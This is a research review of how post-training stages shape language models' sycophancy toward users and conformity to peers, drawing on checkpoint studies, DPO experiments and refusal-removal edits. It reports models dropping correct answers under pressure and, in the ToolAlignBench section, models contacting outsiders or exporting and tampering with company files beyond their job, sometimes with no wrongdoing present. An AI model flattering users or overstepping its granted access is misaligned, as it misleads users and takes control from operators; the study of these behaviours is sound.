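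*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026) tested how 106 models react when a question ends in a prompt for agreement, like the one in the title. Recent frontier models resisted the "right?", but the researchers found no such resistance at any training stage in four open models with published checkpoints. They infer that the newer models may have gone through a training step that the open ones lack, but the checkpoints cannot show whether that step was safety training or something else.

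Developers seldom disclose how much safety training a model has had, so researchers may be tempted to infer it from the model's behaviour, which easily leads to circular reasoning. If a researcher concludes that a model had little safety training only because it joined its peers in harassing someone, the researcher can't then use that model as evidence that models with little safety training join in.

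The circularity is harder to spot when the ranking comes from a separate test. A researcher might rank models by how often they refuse harmful requests, then measure how often they go along with peers who propose something harmful. Both tests partly measure whether the model declines to do harm, so some correlation is almost guaranteed. It would be more informative to find that models that refuse more also resist a group that gives wrong answers to arithmetic questions. In any case, researchers should fix the ranking before the conformity test, using evidence that doesn't depend on the test's outcome, such as a developer's account of how it trained the model.

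A model may also behave differently because the prompt looks like a test, as gpt-oss-120B may have done when Bose's prompt named Asch's experiment. This can affect all four comparisons. Researchers could check for it by disguising the test as ordinary work and seeing whether the difference between the models stays the same.

### Points lost and answers lost

Even when two models are well matched, which one appears more conformist can depend on how researchers measure conformity. In an invented example with 100 questions, a base model answers 40 correctly alone and 20 under peer pressure, while its tuned version answers 90 correctly alone and 60 under pressure. Assuming for simplicity that pressure never turns a wrong answer into a right one, the tuned model loses more correct answers (30 versus 20), but the base model loses a larger share of its correct answers (half versus a third).

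The tuned model has lost 30 percentage points of accuracy and the base model 20, so the tuned model conforms more on this measure. But the base model has lost half of its correct answers and the tuned model only a third, so the base model conforms more when the loss is measured as a share of correct answers. The percentage-point drop is more useful for estimating how many correct answers a group will turn into wrong ones, while the share is better for judging how likely a model is to keep a correct answer.

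The share has the same weakness as the comparison by Zhu and colleagues, which scored the two versions on different questions. In the invented example, the tuned model's 90 correct answers include 50 to questions that the base model couldn't answer. Suppose the tuned model keeps 36 of the 40 answers that both models knew and 24 of the other 50. On the shared questions, it has lost a tenth of its correct answers, while the base model has lost half. De Marez and colleagues avoided this problem by using only shared questions when they compared base and tuned versions directly.

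To capture the shifts in preference that a count of lost answers misses, both De Marez and colleagues and Yao and colleagues use the probabilities a model gives to the right answer and to the wrong one the prompt suggests:

- Lead = log P(right answer) − log P(suggested answer), without pressure
- Push = lead without pressure − lead under pressure

The model switches to the suggested answer only if the pressure shifts its preference by more than its original answer's lead over the suggested one. A tuned model with a larger lead can therefore switch less often than its base model even when the pressure shifts both models' preferences equally. The lead can also grow without any gain in knowledge. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) found that instruction tuning consistently made models more confident but did not consistently make them more accurate.

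De Marez and colleagues found that base models switched answers on 23.3% of the shared questions and tuned models on 16.3%, although the comparison covers only 87 distinct questions. The tuned models had much larger leads, but pressure pushed them further in raw logits than it pushed the base models. After adjusting for the wider range of leads in tuned models, the researchers detected no difference in sensitivity to pressure. They point out that training a model to be less overconfident might therefore make it easier to sway without changing its accuracy.

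## The same model before and after tuning

Zhu and colleagues ran the most direct test of how tuning affects conformity to peers. They tested four pairs of models from 2024, each pairing a base model with the assistant its developer built from it: Meta's Llama 3 (8 billion parameters), Google's Gemma 2 (9 billion), Mistral v0.3 (7 billion) and Alibaba's Qwen2 (7 billion). Each model answered MMLU questions after one to nine other participants had all given the same wrong answer.

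The tuned model conformed less than its base model in all four pairs. The difference was large for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, whose base models already conformed little. Zhu and colleagues plotted the rates but did not report the numbers, so the size of each difference is less certain than its direction.

They attribute the drop to instruction tuning, though it could come from any part of post-training, including safety training. The drop may also depend on the test. Qwen2 looked resistant on MMLU, but Qwen2-7B changed nearly all of its correct answers when faced with six confederates in BenchForm.

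### How confidence protects an answer

Zhu and colleagues also found that, on MMLU, models had higher initial confidence on questions where they never adopted the participants' answer, however many participants there were, than on questions where they adopted it at least once (p < 0.001). They measured initial confidence as the probability a model gave its chosen option when it answered alone.

The pattern was similar on PopQA, where the model writes its own answer instead of picking a letter. The researchers measured confidence there by how consistent the model's answers were. None of the correct PopQA answers from Llama 3's assistant survived every group size, so the researchers instead compared those that lasted up to seven confederates. More confident answers lasted longer, but the model could still abandon them.

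The assistants may simply have conformed less because they were more confident. Yao and colleagues found that post-training widened the gap between a model's first and second choices by a factor of two to twenty, depending on the model and the questions. When a user said "I think the answer is X", the size of the push towards X varied much less than this gap, so whether the model switched depended mostly on how large its gap was.

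If peers have the same kind of effect, the assistants in Zhu and colleagues' test may have given the participants' answers as much weight as the base models did, but kept their own answers because the assistants' leads were larger. Zhu and colleagues only compared confident with unconfident answers from the same model, which doesn't show whether confidence explains the gap between a base model and its assistant. Testing that would require comparing answers with equal leads, as Yao and colleagues did for a single user.

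Larger leads would also make wrong answers harder to correct. Zhu and colleagues kept only correct answers, so their results could not show any such effect. *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier* (2026) tested six methods of reducing conformity. The better a method was at helping models keep correct answers against wrong peers, the fewer corrections those models accepted from peers who were right. If post-training involves the same trade-off, the assistants that resisted wrong participants would also have accepted fewer corrections from right ones.

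### Different questions and copied answers

Filtering for correct answers also meant that a base model and its assistant got different questions, but this probably matters little on MMLU, where tuning barely changes accuracy. Yao and colleagues tested the same version of Mistral, which answered 58% of their MMLU questions correctly both before and after tuning. Some of those correct answers are fragile in either version, since about a quarter would be lucky guesses if the model knows some answers and guesses the rest at random from four options.

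When an assistant knows more than its base model, the extra, harder questions would make it look more conformist. The filter is therefore unlikely to have caused the drop in conformity that Zhu and colleagues found.

Copying is a more serious problem, because a base model may simply continue a run of identical answers. Zhu and colleagues' control with disagreeing participants can't rule this out, and they reported that control for the assistant version of Llama 3, not the base model.

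The researchers also looked at the assistant's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each earlier piece of text contributes to the next one. It fell heavily on the repeated answers and much less on the number of participants. When they replaced the list of answers with a single sentence saying that all earlier participants had chosen B, conformity dropped substantially. The sentence describes the same majority, so much of the original effect must have come from listing the answers one by one.

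Even a fine-tuned assistant responds partly to repetition, which fits Hu and Qu's finding that repeated answers influence a model even when they are not attributed to a speaker. If base models copy repeated text more readily, tuning could lower the conformity rate without changing how a model treats other people's opinions. Yao and colleagues' results make this plausible. In base models, merely mentioning an option had much of the effect of claiming it was right, and a professor's endorsement added only about one logit.

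A smaller experiment by Zhu and colleagues suggests that repetition is not the whole explanation. A user asked Llama 3 a trivia question and stated a wrong belief about the answer only once, so there was no run of identical answers to continue. Tuning still lowered the rate of agreement with the user, from 63.2% in the base model to 25.2% in the assistant. However, the shares of sycophantic and correct answers add up to exactly 100%, so the researchers may have counted every wrong answer as agreement. This would exaggerate the base model's sycophancy if it also made unrelated mistakes.

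### Agreement with a user at each stage

The trivia result fits poorly with the common view that post-training makes models more sycophantic. Studies that compare successive checkpoints of the same model give that view more support, though their findings differ on which stage is responsible.

Blank and colleagues followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model first answered an MMLU question. The user then objected in one of eleven wordings, such as a demand that the model admit its mistake, and the researchers counted how often a correct answer turned into a wrong one. At each stage they used the same 1,000 questions, all of which every model in the study had initially answered correctly. The rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO, and stayed about the same after reinforcement learning.

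Blank and colleagues found no sign that the DPO data rewarded flattery, which would have been an obvious explanation. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found only 11 in which the user corrected a fact. The preferred response did not wrongly give in to the user in any of those 11.

The main cause was the half of the data that paired preferred responses from a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 with rejected responses from a 0.6-billion-parameter version. On the same pushback test, the larger model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the smaller one. DPO moves a model towards whatever distinguishes the preferred responses from the rejected ones. Here that apparently included traces of the larger model's tendency to back down, even though no single example showed it backing down.

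Blank and colleagues tested this explanation by swapping the labels. Training on the two Qwen models' responses gave a rate of 35% when the large model's were the preferred ones and 0.6% when the small model's were. They then trained 15 versions of OLMo 3 with different pairs of writers and compared each version's sycophancy rate with this quantity:

ln(sycophancy rate of the preferred writer ÷ sycophancy rate of the rejected writer)

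It accounted for about three quarters of the variation between the trained models (R² = 0.76). Tülu 3, another open model, became slightly less sycophantic during its official DPO stage, for which a GPT model had picked the better responses from a pool written by many models. When Blank and colleagues rewrote that data with the two Qwen models, DPO instead more than doubled Tülu 3's rate of sycophancy.

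These experiments changed the training data and measured the result, so they are unusually good evidence about cause. They also make it harder to attribute any change in conformity to safety training, because data with no visible connection to giving in changed how often a model gave in. Researchers therefore can't tell which part of post-training matters from the subject of the examples.

Yang and colleagues report that most of the rise happens earlier, by the end of SFT. They ran three tests on checkpoints of OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, a small open model. In the pushback test, a user disputes a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question with four increasingly elaborate rebuttals, the last of which cites a source. In the opinion test, the user describes their background and beliefs and asks the model to choose between two positions, so a model choosing at random would agree with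 the user 50% of the time. The social test measures flattery in personal advice, such as reassuring users who are in the wrong.

| Model and test | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B, pushback | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B, pushback | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B, pushback | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| SmolLM3 3B, opinion | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
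| OLMo 3 7B, opinion | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B, opinion | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| SmolLM3 3B, social | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| OLMo 3 7B, social | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| Tülu 3 8B, social | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), every model had already reached at least 92% of its score after preference training, so Yang and colleagues don't attribute the behaviour to preferences. But the effect of SFT depended on the test. Compared with their base models, all three models agreed with opinions more and flattered more after SFT, but gave in to rebuttals less often.

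OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose most in the last stage, reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. This is surprising because such rewards should favour correct answers, and there is no obvious reason for them to favour agreement.

The measured effect of SFT on sycophancy also depends on which earlier checkpoint is used as the baseline. SmolLM3 went through mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that uses a smaller, better selection of data. Its pushback score had dropped to 24.5% by the end of that stage. SFT then raised it to 53.4%, more than double the mid-training score but still below the base model's.

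The two pushback tests also differ in strength. After SFT, OLMo 3 gave in 12% of the time in Blank and colleagues' test and 60.5% of the time in Yang and colleagues' test, where the rebuttals included false justifications and citations that a model might reasonably take as evidence. DPO may have made OLMo 3 more likely to give in to mere insistence while hardly changing its response to a detailed false argument.

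Yang and colleagues also measured how strongly the training data activated an internal direction associated with sycophancy. SFT data and preference data scored about the same per example, but the models saw 7 to 43 times as many SFT examples. These measurements are only suggestive, because an example can activate the direction without teaching sycophancy. Models that had already been through preference training wrote much of the SFT data, so raters' preferences may have indirectly influenced the models trained on it.

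### Before the answer and after it

Yao and colleagues argue that the studies disagree partly because "sycophancy" covers two behaviours with different origins. They tested 13 checkpoints on four sets of multiple-choice questions. The checkpoints came from five lineages, each made up of a base model and the models trained from it: OLMo 2, Llama 3.1, Tülu 3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

To study deference to a claim that comes with the question, the researchers varied who made the claim and how forcefully. Base models already gave some sources more weight than others. For example, a professor usually moved the answer further than a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Ten comparisons of this kind came out the same way in the base model and the finished assistant in 196 of 200 cases across the lineages and question sets. Post-training often widened the differences between sources, but the assistants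 favoured their original answers by larger margins and switched less often than their base models.

The other behaviour is abandoning an answer the model has already given. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers. The assistants abandoned more than half of their least certain correct answers and, depending on the model, between 6% and 52% of their most certain ones. This tendency appeared by the SFT stage. In Tülu 3, DPO then reduced it, in line with the slight decline that Blank and colleagues measured. In OLMo 2, it grew at every stage.

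The effect was much larger when the user named an alternative answer. Adding "I think the answer is X" to the question changed between 12% and 52% of the tuned models' correct answers, and saying it after the model had answered changed between 61% and 100%. At every tuned stage, OLMo 2 changed all of its most certain answers this way. Qwen2.5's assistant model changed about a quarter of its most certain answers and was more resistant than its base model, so post-training doesn't have to produce this weakness.

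Only three base models contributed to the results on objections, because OLMo 2's base model stopped answering with a letter in the second turn. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied a much larger sample and got different results. They tested 741 checkpoints, mostly from pretraining, across 30 model lineages, and wrote the model's first answer themselves. In one story, someone makes cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy and replaces the chocolate chips with peanuts. The model's scripted verdict is that this was wrong, and the user replies that they are fairly confident it was acceptable. Huang and Cai also ran every story with the opposite verdict.

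Models often drop a scripted verdict without any pressure, so Huang and Cai subtracted the rate at which they did so after an irrelevant remark:

Extra yielding = P(verdict changes after an opposing opinion) − P(verdict changes after an irrelevant remark)

Most lineages showed extra yielding before post-training. In OLMo 3 7B, it rose from 0.24 to 0.59 within 2,000 steps of mid-training, when the developer introduced data containing instructions. K2-Horizon 3.7B yielded from its first published checkpoint. Apertus v1 8B yielded little until SFT, which raised its extra yielding from 0.10 to 0.27. Extra yielding typically changed by about 0.11 between the base model and the finished one, rising in some lineages and falling in others.

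Huang and Cai may have seen more yielding in base models than Yao and colleagues did because a model probably drops a verdict someone else wrote for it more readily than a correct answer of its own. The opposing opinion in Huang and Cai's test also named an alternative, and when the opposing opinion did this in Yao and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1's base model gave up about half of its answers. The OLMo 3 result is a less clear comparison of base and tuned models, because the model had learned from instructions before its post-training began.

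Huang and Cai could also predict which stories a model yields on much better from its own DPO checkpoint than from its base model. For Hermes-3, one of several assistants trained from a shared base model, the user's opinion raised the chance of changing the verdict on the peanut story from 0.12 to 0.94. To see where such weak spots come from, the researchers tried to predict them from other checkpoints, after accounting for verdicts that models changed without pressure. Across six finished models, using the model's own DPO checkpoint removed 85% to 98% of the remaining prediction error. Using an assistant trained differently from the same base removed at most 44%, and using the base model itself removed at most 15%.

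Post-training can thus change which questions a model yields on while barely changing how much it yields on average. The same could be true of conformity to peers, so equal rates before and after tuning would not prove that tuning had no effect.

### Peers, users and timing

Tuned models switched less in Yao and colleagues' first setting, where a single user makes a claim along with the question, so the difference between peers and users may not fully explain how tuning affects conformity. Zhu and colleagues' test resembles that setting because the participants speak before the model has said anything in the conversation. The model's solo answer belongs to a separate prompt. Tuned models also switched less in Zhu and colleagues' trivia test and in De Marez and colleagues' comparison of base and tuned models on shared questions.

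Blank and colleagues found a large rise when objections came after the answer, so the clash may have more to do with the timing of the pressure than its source. A model that has not yet answered has to choose between its own knowledge and a claim. Once it has answered, it may also treat an objection as a request for a correction, because assistants are trained on many examples of users asking for corrections and getting them.

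If timing is what matters, tuned models should conform more than their base models when peers object to an answer the model has already given. Hu and Qu's models answered once before they saw six peers' responses, then gave up more than half of their correct answers. But all six models tested were tuned, so the result doesn't show how their base versions would have behaved.

Some findings don't fit this explanation. Gupta and colleagues put their misleading hints in the question, and in four of their five model families the tuned model gave in far more often than the base model. In Yang and colleagues' pushback test, the user objected after the answer, and the base models gave in most. The researchers scored free-form replies, which base models write less coherently, but they had filtered out some of the incoherent ones. None of the studies explains why base models gave in so much more in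 Zhu and colleagues' tests than in Gupta and colleagues' tests, where they gave in little.

The opinion test shows another limit, because tuning increased agreement in all three models even though users stated their views before the model answered, as in Zhu and colleagues' setting. Perhaps a larger lead mainly keeps a model from changing answers it has learned as facts, and has less effect on matters of opinion. If so, tuning would lower conformity on exam questions and might raise it on matters of taste or politics. Zhu and colleagues also tested models on political questions, but they reported a comparison of base and tuned models only for MMLU.

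### One process or several

Whether findings about users apply to peers depends on how closely sycophancy and conformity are related. Zhang and Chen (2026) argue in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models* that they are one process, and call conformity "scaled sycophancy". They tested 15 models on nearly 3,000 questions, with pressure from either one authoritative user or three unanimous agents. Models that gave in more to the user tended to give in more to the agents.

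The relation is fairly weak. Sycophancy accounted for 31% of the variation in conformity, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.56. With only 15 models, the usual 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.06 to 0.83. A third factor, such as how unsure a model is of its answers, could also produce the correlation. An unsure model will give in to almost any pressure, which would link the two rates even if the model handled users and peers quite differently.

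Zhang and Chen also plotted how each kind of pressure shifted the internal activations of three models from their normal state. In Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, the two kinds shifted them in similar directions. In InternLM3, a model from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the user's pressure acted mainly along one axis of the plot and the group's along the other. Zhang and Chen still count this as support because the angle between the two shifts was less than 90 degrees, which is a generous standard.

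The directions in the other two models may also be similar simply because both kinds of prompt assert a wrong answer and the activations reflect that assertion. Testing a prompt with the same wrong answer but no speaker, like Hu and Qu's, would show how much of the shared direction is related to social pressure.

Their third argument is that a model gives in when the social signal is stronger than its knowledge. They define the signal as the rise in the wrong answer's logit under pressure, and the knowledge as the right answer's lead without pressure. A simple boundary based on these two numbers predicted 73% to 90% of outcomes in the three models. This result nearly follows from arithmetic, because the answer changes once the rise exceeds the lead. The effect of a stray letter in the prompt would fit the same rule, so the rule can't show that users and peers act through a common mechanism.

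Groups influence some models more than a single user does and others less, so a group is not simply a stronger version of a single user. Qwen2.5 had a more than 60% chance of giving in to aggressive group pressure even when it was almost certain of its answer, and it gave in less to a single user. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) found the opposite order in five models that accept images. A plain statement of the wrong answer changed their answers 57.9% of the time on average, compared with 45.1% for an appeal to authority and 39.8% for an appeal to social consensus. All models may still share a single process and weigh their sources differently, but then a model's response to users would reveal little about its response to groups, which is what a researcher would want to predict.

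Even agreement with a single user may involve more than one process. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, compared three proposed types of sycophancy across 948 situations. The replies were so similar that a classifier reading only the text identified the type 57.8% of the time. But from the fourteenth layer onwards, the model's activations separated the three types perfectly, and the types relied on different attention circuits. Differences between the situations could explain some of this separation. Still, if sycophancy alone has three mechanisms, it would be surprising if it shared a single mechanism with peer conformity.

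*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (2026) takes a middle position, treating conformity to a group and agreement with a user as distinct behaviours that both involve sensitivity to social cues. This position fits the evidence best. Findings about one behaviour can suggest hypotheses about the other, but the 12% and 32% measured in OLMo 3 cannot replace a measurement with peers.

### No checkpoint study of peer conformity

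No published study appears to have measured conformity to peers at each stage of a model's training. Huang and Cai list the closest studies, which follow behaviour through training but don't test a model against a group.

*The One-Word Census* (2026) reports conformity at successive checkpoints of several open models, defined as giving the answer that most other models give to the same question. The models don't see each other's answers, so this does not measure social influence. In OLMo 3.1 32B, the share of responses matching the most common answer rose from 23% in the base model to 54% after supervised fine-tuning and changed little afterwards. Part of the rise came from the model learning to answer questions at all, since the base model was only continuing text.

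The result still suggests that a group of tuned models may agree because post-training has given them the same preferred answers, rather than because they influenced one another.

Researchers could run the missing experiment on OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose checkpoints are public. They would ask every checkpoint the same questions, with peers speaking before the model answers in one version and after it answers in another. They would also need a version without peers and one in which the peers are right. Comparing answers with equal leads would show whether a training stage had changed the peers' influence or only the model's confidence. The experiment could trace a change in conformity to SFT, DPO or reinforcement learning, but not to the safety examples within that stage.

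## Experiments that alter one trained behaviour

Comparing checkpoints can show that a whole stage of training changed how much a model conforms, but each stage mixes safety examples with other training data. Researchers can better isolate the effect of safety training by changing one learned behaviour in a finished assistant.

The best-known way to alter one trained behaviour is to remove refusal. The edited model has had the same training as the original assistant and differs from it mainly in whether it refuses. If one conformed more than the other, unfamiliarity with chat prompts could not explain the difference, though it might if a base model were compared with the assistant trained from it.

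### How separate refusal is from the rest of the model

The comparison isolates refusal only if refusal can be separated from the rest of what the model learned. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives some reason to think it can, at least in OLMo 3. The paper compares directions in the model's activations at different points in training, using a similarity score of 1 for identical directions and about 0 for unrelated ones. The directions that separate moral from neutral text had settled by the end of pretraining, and post-training rotated them by only about 40 degrees. The refusal direction had a similarity of 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model, so post-training must have built most of it.

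Removing that direction from OLMo 3 cut its refusal rate from 0.25 to zero but barely changed its score on moral judgements (0.73 against 0.75), so the edited model could apparently still tell right from wrong. In a further test on 42 matched pairs of requests, refusal depended mostly on a narrow signal that the request was harmful, and much less on the wider moral content the model used for its judgements. Llama 3.1's refusals, by contrast, drew on that wider content, so removing them might disturb more of the model.

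Standard benchmarks also suggest that the edit has few side effects. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports that removing refusal changed scores on MMLU and two other general tests by at most one point, but lowered the TruthfulQA score by 7.1 points. A model that scores lower on TruthfulQA repeats more popular misconceptions, which is close to what a conformity test measures.

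Edited copies of the same model can also differ in how much they still refuse. In that study, the stock model complied with 14.5% of harmful requests, the researchers' own edited copy with 55.5%, and a publicly available edited copy with 82.5%. Studies of "refusal removal" may therefore have removed quite different amounts of refusal.

### Share prices and the limits of the edit

Fafuła's share-price experiment shows that removing refusal can affect a task that gives a model no reason to refuse. Each model played the research director of an investment fund. It read briefs from four analysts and a debate in which experts argued for a rise or a fall, then predicted which way a share would move over the coming week. Each model made five predictions per company per week, for 60 companies on the Warsaw Stock Exchange over 18 weeks. The two unmodified models made 10,800 decisions in total and never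 refused.

Fafuła chose weekly price movements because they are close to random. No model can predict them well through skill, so a steady difference between two versions suggests a difference in inclination. Both edited copies predicted a rise more often than the unedited models, as he had predicted in his preregistration. The gap persisted in weeks when the market fell, at 9.0 points for Gemma and 10.3 for Qwen, so the edited copies weren't merely reacting more strongly to good news.

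On a scale from 0 to 1, the edited Qwen's average stated confidence rose by 0.109, while the edited Gemma's fell by 0.008. The prompt also asked each model to criticise its own decision in one sentence. In both families, the edited copies wrote longer criticisms, with fewer words of doubt and more words of concession, such as "although".

Fafuła concludes that an edit aimed at refusals disturbed an unrelated part of decision-making, in a direction that depends on the model. He argues against the alternative explanation that the stock models leaned towards optimism all along and the edit let them speak more freely. The stock models never refused the task, so no refusal was holding back a hidden opinion. Releasing the models from a restraint should also have made both more confident, but one became less confident.

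Neither argument is decisive. Safety training can restrain a model without making it refuse. In the study of criminal courts, judges flagged 12.3% of the stock model's summaries as sanitised, compared with 3.7% after the edit. The argument from confidence rests on a change in Gemma's confidence of less than a hundredth of the scale. Fafuła shows that the share of Gemma's decisions with a confidence of 0.60 or lower rose from 16% to 30%, but he chose that threshold after seeing the data. Both families also used fewer words of doubt, which is roughly what one would expect if the edit had let them speak more freely. Still, it is hard to see why safety training would have suppressed optimism about Polish shares, so a side effect of the edit seems the likelier explanation.

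Fafuła also raises the possibility that the edited copies became more positive or agreeable in general. A more agreeable model might also conform more to its peers. His experiment cannot settle this, because the experts in the debate always argued both sides, so there was no majority to follow. In addition, all the decisions came from one task, in Polish, with edited copies made by a single publisher.

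### Reporting an employer's wrongdoing

*ToolAlignBench* (Keluskar, Bhattacharjee and Liu, 2026) tested models in situations where safety training might lead them to oppose the organisation they work for. The models were asked to summarise a company's confidential documents and write internal logs. In 64 scenarios, the documents revealed wrongdoing, such as the sale of expired medicines or $847 million of improperly recorded revenue. Another 64 scenarios had the same format but contained no wrongdoing. The models could also send emails and export, alter or delete files.

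The researchers ran each scenario five times with four stock models and an edited, uncensored copy of each. They recorded how often a model contacted outsiders, such as regulators or journalists, and how often it overstepped its job at all, by contacting outsiders, exporting files or tampering with them. Each cell below gives the stock model's rate followed by the edited copy's.

| Model | Contacted outsiders (wrongdoing) | Overstepped in any way (wrongdoing) | Overstepped in any way (nothing wrong) |
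|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 12B | 43.4% → 6.9% | 57.8% → 30.9% | 29.0% → 26.3% |
| Mistral 24B | 27.5% → 0.3% | 84.1% → 65.3% | 11.3% → 18.5% |
| Llama 8B | 17.5% → 18.4% | 61.6% → 86.3% | 28.8% → 50.3% |
| Qwen-Coder 32B | 7.2% → 5.0% | 52.5% → 64.1% | 42.1% → 16.9% |

Keluskar and colleagues don't list the last column, but it follows from their averages over all 128 scenarios. Like the ordinary coding tasks in David and Gervais's study, it shows whether an edited copy's behaviour changed only where wrongdoing was involved.

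The edit changed Gemma selectively. The edited copy overstepped about as often as the stock model when nothing was wrong but much less often when something was, so it had largely stopped reacting to the wrongdoing. The edited Llama overstepped more in both kinds of scenario, which looks like a general loss of restraint in using its tools and is weak evidence about safety training. The edited Qwen overstepped more in one kind of scenario and less in the other. It also completed the assigned logging in only 74.8% of runs, down from 97.3%, so the edit may have damaged the model.

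Mistral's fall is the largest, to one run out of 320, but it is harder to interpret. The edited versions of Mistral and Llama both come from Dolphin, a series of uncensored models that its makers usually produce by further training. If they made these two that way, each differs from its original in more than its refusals. The edited Mistral had also changed only narrowly. It had almost stopped telling outsiders, but it still exported or tampered with files in most of the wrongdoing scenarios, so it had not learned to stay within its job.

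Keluskar and colleagues conclude that safety training can lead a model to act against its employer's instructions. Gemma's results support this. The edit that stopped Gemma from refusing harmful requests also removed most of its tendency to report harm it came across when nobody had asked it to do anything harmful. This counts against the prediction that safety training has no effect where there is nothing to refuse.

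Over all scenarios, the edited Gemma raised concerns inside the company in 23.4% of runs, compared with 51.7% for the stock model, and Mistral's rate fell from 35.3% to 10.3%. The edited copies therefore raised fewer concerns both inside and outside the company. Greater loyalty doesn't explain this, because a loyal employee who finds expired medicines might keep quiet outside the company but still tell the compliance department. The experiment did not test whether the edited copies would join colleagues in the wrongdoing, since the scenarios contained no colleagues to join.

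A model that contacts the authorities isn't clearly better, since the stock Gemma did so in about 9% of the runs in which the documents showed nothing wrong. Safety training doesn't have to produce this behaviour. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, contacted outsiders in 0.3% of runs. The researchers attribute this to training that ranks the operator's instructions above other text, but the models come from different developers, so other differences could also be responsible.

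### Sycophancy and refusal come apart

Some researchers remove a model's refusal behaviour and look for changes in its other behaviour. In *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, Wang, Zou and Wu (2026) instead reduced sycophancy and looked for changes in refusal. They suspected that models comply with some harmful requests because they are sycophantic, so reducing sycophancy should make them refuse more.

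In one experiment, researchers searched three Qwen3.5 base models for an internal feature that was more active in sycophantic answers than in independent ones. They then fine-tuned each model on 1,000 sycophantic answers mixed with 1,000 ordinary ones. In some runs, they artificially switched the feature on throughout training. The reasoning is that if the activated feature already makes the model sycophantic, training will change the weights less to produce that behaviour, so the model should be less sycophantic once the feature is no longer switched on artificially.

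Fine-tuning the largest model, which has 35 billion parameters, with the added feature produced a share of sycophantic replies 53.5 percentage points lower than the same fine-tuning without it. But the model's refusal rate on 296 harmful requests was only 1.7 points higher. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43.0 points and refusals fell by 7.1. Pushing the feature in the opposite direction made all three models more sycophantic and left their refusal rates roughly unchanged.

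Wang and colleagues found no consistent link between sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests, even though their set-up favoured finding one. Harmful requests made up a seventh of the examples they used to find the feature, and in those examples the sycophantic answer was the one that complied. This suggests that the two behaviours are largely separate.

Sycophancy and refusal did appear connected when the user applied pressure. The researchers added a short appeal to each harmful request, such as invoking trust or expressing disappointment. Sycophantic fine-tuning had lowered the largest model's refusals of these requests by 27.7 points, and adding the feature during training restored 26.4 of them. In the middle-sized model it restored 14.5 of 25.3 points. Both models still refused less often than their base versions, but the smallest model refused 9.8 points more often than its base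 version. Wang and colleagues selected which trained versions to report, and some of the training recipes were exploratory, so these figures probably overstate the method's effect. The researchers added the feature only while training models on sycophantic answers, so the results do not show that making an ordinary assistant less sycophantic would help it refuse under pressure.

If the same holds for groups, a model could respond differently to peers who merely state a wrong answer than to peers who urge it to join them. Most conformity tests use only peers who state an answer.

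Changing a trait through the model's activations also risks changing other behaviour. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction intended to capture sycophancy instead captured agreement in general. Steering the model away from it reduced agreement with correct statements about hard facts by 30% when the prompt was neutral. A model edited this way would seem independent in any test where the peers are always wrong, because such a test can't detect a drop in agreement with correct statements.

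### Training a model to handle misleading peers

Song, Pala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, directly altered how models respond to peers. Their test, KAIROS, imitates a quiz contest. The model first answers each question alone. It then sees four earlier rounds and the current answers of three to six other players, who may repeat its answer or contradict it. If the model was right, the players who contradict it give a tempting or an implausible wrong answer. If it was wrong, they give the correct answer or another tempting wrong one.

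The researchers started from five finished assistants with 3 to 14 billion parameters, from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families. (They call these "Base" models, although all five had been through their developers' post-training.) They tried prompts that gave the model a confident persona or asked it to reflect on its answer. They also tried supervised fine-tuning on correct answers, and reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. To measure robustness, they used the relative change in accuracy once the other players appeared:

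Change = (accuracy with peers − accuracy alone) ÷ accuracy alone

| Version | Accuracy with peers | Change from answering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Original assistant | 52.4% | −7.7% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 45.1% | −15.8% |
| After reinforcement learning with peers | 59.1% | −7.3% |

Supervised fine-tuning made the models easier to sway, even though the training examples included misleading peers and always gave the right answer as the target. The share of correct answers the models kept fell by 16.3 percentage points, and the share of corrections they accepted rose by 6.6 points. They may have learned to copy peers who disagree with them, which can often work well for a model that has to answer without reasoning first. Llama 3.2 3B adopted the correct answer 94.5% of the time when peers offered it, up from 44.1% before training.

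Reinforcement learning produced the most accurate models, but Song and colleagues report its effect on robustness inconsistently. Their abstract says the best-performing version was less robust than the original assistants, while their detailed averages show almost no difference. With the simplest reward, four of the five models lost a smaller share of their accuracy under peer influence than they had before this training, and only the smallest Qwen model lost a larger share.

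Another run of the reinforcement learning left the unreliable peers out of the training examples, which isolates their effect. On reasoning questions, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with peers scored 73.8% alone and 72.9% with peers present. The one trained without peers scored higher alone, at about 81%, but fell to about 66% with peers present. Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.2 3B showed the same pattern, but the smallest Qwen model showed hardly any difference.

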